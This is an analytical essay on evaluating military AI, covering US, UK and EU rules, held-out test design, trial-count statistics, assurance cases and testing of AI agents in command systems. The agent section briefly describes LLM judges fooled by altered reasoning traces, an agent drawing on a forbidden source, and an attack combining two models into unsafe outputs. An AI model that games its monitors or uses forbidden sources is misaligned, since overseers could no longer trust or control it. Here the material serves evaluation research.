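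Critics object mainly to the lack of detail. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays "lip service" to rights but gives agencies little idea how to protect them. EPIC points out that the memorandum contains nothing to replace the framework's banned uses, list of high-impact uses or minimum practices. EPIC is concerned with privacy and civil liberties, but the minimum practices it wants back include the five points on data.

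*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains two separate assessments, both more favourable. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum requires speed and safeguards together, and calls its standard for AI systems "precise". Nguyen adds that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it, and wants Congress to write the main elements into law and fund independent evaluation. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official under Biden, finds "more continuity than change" between Biden's and Trump's policies but doubts that the Trump White House will carry out its own policy.

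Horowitz is largely right about continuity in the principles, since both texts require testing and hold commanders or agency heads accountable, but the rules on data changed. In 2025, an official who asked a supplier where its training data came from could cite a rule that required an answer. Under NSPM-11, the official has to persuade the supplier or rely on a contract that requires one. Better testing could partly make up for this, because it reveals poor performance whatever the cause, but only in the conditions that testers include. Knowing what data a model was trained on helps them choose those conditions.

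### Britain and the European Union

Britain's equivalent is JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive from November 2024. It covers the whole life of an AI system, including its data and testing, and requires the main defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. Unlike the American framework, it also applies to AI in weapons. Because it is internal policy, ministers can change it without a vote in Parliament, and it binds suppliers only through their contracts.

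The EU's AI Act has the most explicit legal duty on representativeness. Article 10 requires the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose, and to reflect the particular geographical, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used. A face-recognition system for a border post in Greece would need data suited to that post's travellers and cameras, and good results on web photographs would not be enough. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for border systems.

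The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company runs them. The exclusion depends on the use, so a company that sells the same recognition model to an army and a border agency has to meet Article 10 for the border agency. The army may benefit from the better documentation, but the data will describe travellers at a checkpoint. The army would have to establish whether those travellers resemble the people its cameras will film.

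## Test evidence that a system fits a particular use

The American rules call for rigorous or realistic tests, and the EU's Article 10 calls for data suited to the place of use, but neither specifies what result would be good enough. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, show how much test results depend on the design of the test. They trained models to work out a person's position in a mine. Testing on a random sample of the same recordings overstated precision by a median of 0.41, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with testing on a new person and phone. The random test also did not reliably predict which model would do best on the new person and phone.

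### Holding out phones, people and time

Satellite navigation does not work underground, but ore distorts the earth's magnetic field slightly differently in each gallery of a mine. Two people walked through a historic German silver mine with three smartphones in a hand-held bracket. A network's task was to predict the section of gallery, nominally 25 metres long, and usually the direction of walking, from 14 seconds or less of magnetic readings. There were 95 possible answers. Precision is the share of predictions naming a given section that were correct, averaged over all sections.

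Platte and colleagues trained 112 versions of the model, varying settings such as network size and input type, and compared three test designs.

| Test data | Median precision |
|---|---|
| Random sample of the same recordings | 0.99 |
| A phone absent from the training data | 0.80 |
| A person and a phone absent from the training data | 0.53 |

The random test scored so high partly because the examples overlapped. In the extreme case, each 14-second stretch of readings began 0.02 seconds after the previous one, so consecutive stretches shared 99.86% of their readings. Splitting such examples at random puts a near-copy of almost every test example into the training set. Neighbouring video frames and radar images from neighbouring directions cause the same problem.

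Among the 83 versions that scored above 0.95 on the random test, the higher-scoring ones tended to do worse with a new phone or person. The type of input helps explain this, since some versions also received the phone's tilt, which may have let them learn how a particular person held the phone at a particular spot. In a second mine, adding tilt to one type of input raised median precision by 0.01 on the random test but lowered it by 0.20 with a new phone, so a buyer who relied on the random test would have chosen the input that did worse with a new phone.

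The researchers returned to the silver mine 34 months later with a phone released after they had trained the models. The walker was the person whose data they had left out of training for the hardest test. With the best type of input, median precision was 0.42 across the 42 answers possible in the part of the mine still accessible, compared with 0.66 in the original test on a new person. Guessing would have scored 0.02. Part of the fall came from uncertainty about where the original markers had stood, so the fall gives an upper limit on how much the magnetic patterns had changed.

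With two other types of input, the models placed the walker in inaccessible parts of the mine more than 40% of the time. A score that covered only the accessible sections did not reflect these errors. A vehicle recogniser could make the same kind of error by reporting types of vehicle that are no longer at the front.

Each mine had only two walkers, so 0.41 is a poor estimate of the gap for other people, let alone other systems. The test design is easier to apply elsewhere. A vehicle detector on a drone can be tested on new cameras, crews and seasons, in place of new phones, people and dates. The MSTAR radar images are a reason to add new sites and individual vehicles. Developers should assign whole flights and sites to training or testing before they cut the video into frames. If they have footage from only four sites, they can hold out each in turn and report all four scores.

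### Stating the envelope and the conditions

Suppose an army wants to use a detector to warn convoys about armoured vehicles ahead. The evaluators begin with the operating envelope, the stated conditions in which the army may use the system once tests show that it works there. This envelope covers one model of drone with its daylight camera, flying 300 to 1,500 metres above farmland and villages, in daylight and with at least three kilometres of visibility. An analyst reviews every detection the system flags. The envelope excludes night, forests, towns and any use of the flags to aim a weapon.

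The last exclusion concerns the task rather than the surroundings. A detector reliable enough to warn a driver may be too unreliable to choose a target, even with the same camera over the same field.

The evaluators then divide the envelope by factors likely to change the result. They choose three kinds of ground (fields without snow, snow-covered fields and villages), two levels of concealment (in the open and partly covered) and two height ranges, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 conditions. Adding five types of vehicle would make 60, so the evaluators have to decide which differences matter most. In the radar tests, a new scene or viewing angle lowered accuracy far more than a new radar band did.

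Combinatorial testing can reduce the number of combinations to test. Six of the twelve are enough to include every pair of conditions, such as snow with partial cover or villages with high flight. This finds failures efficiently, but it cannot show how often the detector fails in the six combinations left out.

For each condition, testers need data that the developers have never seen. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) distinguishes four datasets. Developers train the model on one and adjust its settings with another. They share a third with the testers, so that both sides can measure the finished model in the same way. Testers withhold the fourth, the independent test set, from the developers. It must represent operating conditions and include examples unlike the training data.

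A military exercise is a good source for the fourth set because the organisers know where every vehicle is, including those that analysts would miss in ordinary drone video. The manual also allows synthetic data in the independent set. Evaluators should report results on synthetic data separately, because simulated images can differ from real ones in ways that affect accuracy, as they did in the radar experiments.

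### Setting limits and counting trials

The acceptable rate of each error depends on its consequences. Missing a tank could get a convoy's crew killed, so the army in the example wants the detector to miss fewer than 1% of vehicles. A false flag takes up about 30 seconds of an analyst's time. If analysts can spare ten minutes for each hour of video, the limit is 20 false flags an hour. If the detector aimed a weapon instead, a false flag on a bus would be the worse error, and the limits would have to change.

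One trial is one separate encounter with a vehicle, and the detector fails if it does not mark the vehicle in time for a warning. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To show at 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the evaluators need enough trials that a detector with a 1% failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect result:

0.99^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n = 299.

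Twelve conditions therefore need 12 × 299 = 3,588 trials, all without a failure. The table shows how the number of trials needed for one condition depends on the limit and on how many failures occur.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 76 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 153 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 773 |

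Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1%, which a weapon might require, takes 2,995 trials without a failure. Spreading 299 trials across all twelve conditions would require much less testing, but each condition would get only about 25 trials. A perfect result in 25 trials shows only that the failure rate is below about 11%.

Requiring zero failures can also reject a very good detector. One that misses only 0.1% of vehicles, a tenth of the limit, has a 74% chance of passing 299 trials without a failure, but only about a 3% chance of doing so in all twelve conditions. If the evaluators run 773 trials in each condition (9,276 in total) and allow up to three failures per condition, its chance of passing in all twelve rises to about 91%. They must set the number of trials and allowed failures beforehand, because a team that keeps testing until the result looks good can pass a bad detector.

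The 95% confidence also applies to each condition separately. To be 95% confident that all twelve failure rates are below 1%, the evaluators can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% risk of error by twelve. Each condition then needs 546 trials without a failure, or 6,552 in total.

### What the arithmetic assumes

These numbers assume independent trials. Suppose the evaluators have 300 encounters, 30 from each of ten flights. Encounters on the same flight share the weather, the light and the crew, so their results tend to agree. If the correlation between results within a flight is 0.2, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that a whole flight succeeds or fails together, the data contain about as much information as

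300 / (1 + 29 × 0.2) ≈ 44

independent trials. Adding flights would help much more than taking more images from the same ten.

The test encounters must also be a random sample of those the army will face in each condition. A "partly covered" vehicle in an exercise may be a clean one under a new net, while at the front it may be hidden by branches, mud and a ruined wall. More exercise trials cannot correct that difference. The calculation also assumes that the labels are correct and the model has not changed, so a retrained version needs new tests.

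Retraining can be risky even when the data and settings stay the same. Platte and colleagues trained one configuration 77 times, and 34 of those runs collapsed, giving the same answer for every input. Average performance across the runs was still well above chance. They recommend training a configuration at least 59 times before relying on it, for the same reason that 59 trials without a failure can rule out a 5% failure rate. An army that buys one finished model can test that model directly, but if the supplier retrains it every few weeks, the army also needs to know how often retraining produces a bad model.

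### Adapting old results to a new mix

Evaluators can reweight a test set that has the wrong proportions, but it then contains less information than the number of images suggests. In the earlier example, 950 clear images and 50 with snow had to represent a campaign in which 60% of images would show snow. If p is each condition's share in use and n its number of test images, the effective sample size is

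1 / Σ(p² / n) = 1 / (0.6² / 50 + 0.4² / 950) ≈ 136.

The 1,000 images therefore provide roughly as much information about the campaign as 136 images drawn from it at random. If accuracy is about 50%, the margin of error is roughly 8 percentage points instead of 3.

The formula assumes that results vary about equally in snow and clear weather. Reweighting assumes that the old snow images are like the new ones, and that accuracy within each kind of weather has not changed. If those assumptions hold, adding 300 snow images would raise the effective size to about 835, while adding 300 clear-weather images would leave it at about 136.

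### Reporting the results

The evaluators report each condition separately because an overall score would hide what the army most needs to know. The table shows invented results for four of the twelve conditions.

| Condition | Trials | Misses | Miss rate could be as high as | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fields without snow, in the open, low flight | 299 | 0 | 1.0% | Approve |
| Snow, in the open, low flight | 299 | 3 | 2.6% | Test further |
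| Village, partly covered, low flight | 120 | 30 | 32% | Exclude |
| Snow, partly covered, high flight | 0 | Unknown | Unknown | Exclude |

The test in the second row does not support the claim. The detector missed vehicles in 3 of 299 trials (1.0%), which seems close to the limit, but a detector that misses 2.6% of vehicles could plausibly produce the same result.

The evaluators can now write a claim that others can check. It states the detector version, the drone and camera, the approved conditions, the two error limits and the test dates. It also lists what nobody tested, such as decoys, new paint schemes and vehicle types absent from the exercise. It gives an expiry date and lists the changes that would make the claim expire sooner, such as new camera software.

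### What each kind of evidence can support

Trials like these are only one source of evidence, and few buyers will have enough of them at the start. The table ranks six kinds of evidence, roughly from the weakest to the strongest support for a claim that a system fits its use.

| Evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor benchmark | The model can perform the general task | Whether the test resembles the use |
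| Data documentation | The model had a chance to learn certain conditions | How well it learned them |
| Held-out field data | Error rates in the recorded conditions | Other conditions, and what users do with the output |
| Stress tests | Where performance breaks down, for example in smoke | How often such cases occur |
| Operational trials with real users | People and system can do the job together | Rare events and new enemy tactics |
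| Monitored limited release | Performance at the places and times of the release | Other places and seasons, and errors nobody notices |

Which evidence is stronger can depend on the question. A limited release in summer is weaker evidence of how a system performs in snow than a winter stress test. Evaluators can use data documentation to decide which conditions to test most. Trials with users can also reveal problems that tests on recordings cannot. For example, a detector may find 99% of vehicles, but a convoy will still get no warning if the analyst is too busy to pass it on. Under the Department of Defense manual, testers are to examine workload and whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour.

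Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that data from real use are easy to overinterpret. In their example of self-driving cars, California published reports of how often companies' test cars dropped out of automated driving, and people used the reports to compare companies even though the companies drove in different places and conditions. National crash reports have a similar limitation because they omit the distance driven.

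Suppose one unit reports 5 missed vehicles in 1,000 flying hours and another reports 20 in 8,000. The second unit reports four times as many misses but half as many per hour. It could still have missed a larger share of the vehicles it met, since it may have met fewer per hour or checked its footage less carefully. Lin and colleagues therefore want evaluators to state the number of opportunities for error, the conditions and the basis of comparison before they draw conclusions. They also note that the operator often holds the best data and has an interest in the result.

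### Assurance cases and their weak points

An assurance case brings such evidence together. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) define it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim is true. Several of them worked in CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office. In their framework, the main claim is that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks "while operating within its defined scope". Developers divide this claim into smaller ones and collect evidence for each. After the responsible officials accept the case, the developers must maintain it by monitoring the system and reassessing it after major changes.

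For the convoy detector, the smaller claims would include that it misses fewer than 1% of vehicles in the approved conditions, that the software shuts off outside those conditions, and that analysts pass on warnings in time. Each claim needs different evidence. Separating the claims can expose gaps that would not show in a single test report. For instance, if the detector used a database of known enemy positions, the case would need a claim about how old the entries are, which image tests could not support.

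The argument that connects the evidence to the claim is often the weakest part of the case. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) warn that sound evidence and a clear claim can look convincing together even when nobody has examined the link between them. For example, the evidence might come from snow in Norway while the claim covers snow in Ukraine. Someone then has to explain why the difference does not matter, or narrow the claim.

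An assurance case can also become a way to justify a decision already made. The framework lets developers set the protocols and criteria by which officials judge their confidence, and it sets no minimum performance. This flexibility suits very different systems, but a developer under pressure could choose an easy standard. A reviewer from outside the programme could reduce that risk by looking for evidence against each claim. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that programmes need more detail before they can apply the framework.

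### The Pentagon's guidance and the accreditation of models

The Department of Defense manual is the closest the Pentagon has come to requiring this kind of evidence. It requires testers to define the operational space for operational tests and explain the system's performance throughout it. Programme managers must give testers access to the training data and decide in advance which changes after fielding will trigger new tests. The manual also suggests measuring how similar the test data are to the training data and to the operational environment. Such measurements could have exposed the shared grass in the MSTAR images.

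It does not set sample sizes or pass marks, so a programme could run 30 trials per condition and still follow it. It also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. The office that issued it has since had to cut its staff by about half.

The Department of Defense's guide to testing during development, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), acknowledges that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components and that results are hard to generalise. It therefore recommends involving testers from the start, writing testable requirements, and using mathematical proofs where possible. It also leaves most of the problems of generative AI to later editions. The Pentagon published a separate *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous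 Systems Guidebook* (2025) that September. More changes are likely. GAO reports that, as of March 2026, the Pentagon planned to revise its policies on testing weapon systems by the end of the year.

In August 2024, the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, announced a pilot called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM). The pilot aimed to set a government standard for the reliability of computer vision models (DefenseScoop). Its goals included a standard evaluation framework and better risk management (MeriTalk).

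Accreditation under AGAIM judges how a programme develops and tests its models, according to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *NGA launches GEOINT-specific Artificial Intelligence Model Accreditation Pilot* (2024). Accreditation could prevent common mistakes, such as testing on near-copies of the training images, across many models at once. But a careful programme can still produce a model that fails in snow, so a unit would also need test results for its own intended use. No results from the pilot appear to be public, including how many models it has accredited or rejected.

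### Agents in command systems

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network. Its AI agents will continuously search intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing which sources to search and which tools to use. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". If the agents use generative models, as most current agents do, the 2024 manual does not cover them. According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon has also used its GenAI.mil tool to create 100,000 agents. That is far too many to run a field trial of each.

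Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, all of which hold less well for AI agents. One is that repeated trials are independent samples from a stable process. An agent can produce different plans from the same orders, so two headquarters using the same system may receive different advice even though neither has made a mistake. Evaluators therefore have to run each scenario many times with the same model, tools and starting memory, and report how much the results vary.

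Running one scenario many times cannot replace testing varied scenarios. If an agent plans one river crossing 299 times without a failure, its failure rate for that crossing is probably below 1%, but its failure rate for other crossings could be much higher. Sixty scenarios with five runs each would be a better test of general ability, though the 300 runs would not count as 300 independent trials.

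An agent has more chances to make errors in a long task. If it has a 99% chance of completing each step correctly, and errors are independent and permanent, it has a 61% chance of completing 50 steps without an error (0.99^50). Real agents sometimes notice and correct mistakes, but an early error can also cause later ones. Evaluators need to test tasks as long as those commanders will assign, because shorter tests will miss many of these failures.

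Testing also has to cover the agent's steps, not just its final plan. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that proposes moving a maintenance team and a unit that protects the main force an hour before it attacks. A test that treats both moves as ordinary reassignments might check only the first and miss the dangerous one. A plan can also look sound even though the agent used a forbidden source to make it.

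Some testers use another language model to judge the record of an agent's steps, which is much cheaper than paying experts. Richard and colleagues cite experiments in which changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised these judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. Evaluators should check such a judge against human experts before relying on it, and use it mainly to find cases for people to examine.

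An agent that keeps a memory from one watch to the next can change its behaviour even when its software stays the same, and the usual process would not require a new test. The officer who takes over may also be unable to distinguish what the agent observed from what it inferred. One proposed check is to keep a copy of the agent as originally tested, give it a sample of live inputs and compare its answers with those of the agent in use. If the answers differed, staff could see that the old test results might no longer apply, though not which answer was right.

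Agents that work together also need to be tested together. A supply plan and a strike plan can each be sound but assume different timetables, and the conflict appears only when another agent combines them. In one experiment, an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3% of the time alone. The experiment tested a deliberate attack rather than a command system, but it is good evidence that models that are safe individually can produce unsafe results together.

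Narrower claims are easier to support. For example, ordinary software could block any agent's order that would move a protecting unit without a commander's approval. Testers can check that rule far more thoroughly than the agent's judgement. Richard and colleagues inferred the problems they describe from how agents work, without testing a military system, and many of the methods they discuss are still new. Classified programmes may also have unpublished solutions.

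### Whether a future war can be sampled

No test can establish in advance how well a system will perform on average in the next war, because nobody can take a random sample of battles that have not happened. Richard and colleagues point out that makers of self-driving cars can list weather, road types and speeds, while the conditions of military operations are hard to list this way and include an opponent who tries to deceive the system.

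A claim about the failure rate in each condition requires much less knowledge of the future than a claim about the overall rate. The overall rate is a weighted average of the rates in each condition, so it can't exceed the worst of them. If the convoy detector misses fewer than 1% of vehicles in each of the twelve conditions, it will miss fewer than 1% in any mix of them, even if an opponent moves every tank into a village and puts it under partial cover. This is a good reason to run 546 trials per condition, which give 95% confidence that all twelve limits hold at once.

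The guarantee ends where the listed conditions end. If a share u of encounters falls outside them, the overall failure rate could be as high as

(1 − u) × 1% + u × 100%.

If u is 10%, that comes to 10.9%. A new disguise can put an encounter outside the list even when the ground, cover and height look familiar. The striped Russian trucks in Ukraine may be an example.

Evaluators can reduce this gap but cannot close it. They can hire a team to invent disguises and attack the detector before an enemy does, though the team will not think of everything. They can set claims to expire soon when the opponent adapts quickly. They can also prepare to collect and label a small random sample of images in the first days of a war. The Department of Defense manual already provides for an independent test set that grows over time, so those images could be added to it.

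In a new kind of war, the tested conditions may be too narrow to be useful, and a commander may reasonably decide to use the system outside them. A written list of those conditions still helps with that decision. For Maven's early models, a list based on tests in Afghanistan would have excluded snow and tanks, so officers who took the system to Europe in 2022 would have known before using it that no test supported its use there.
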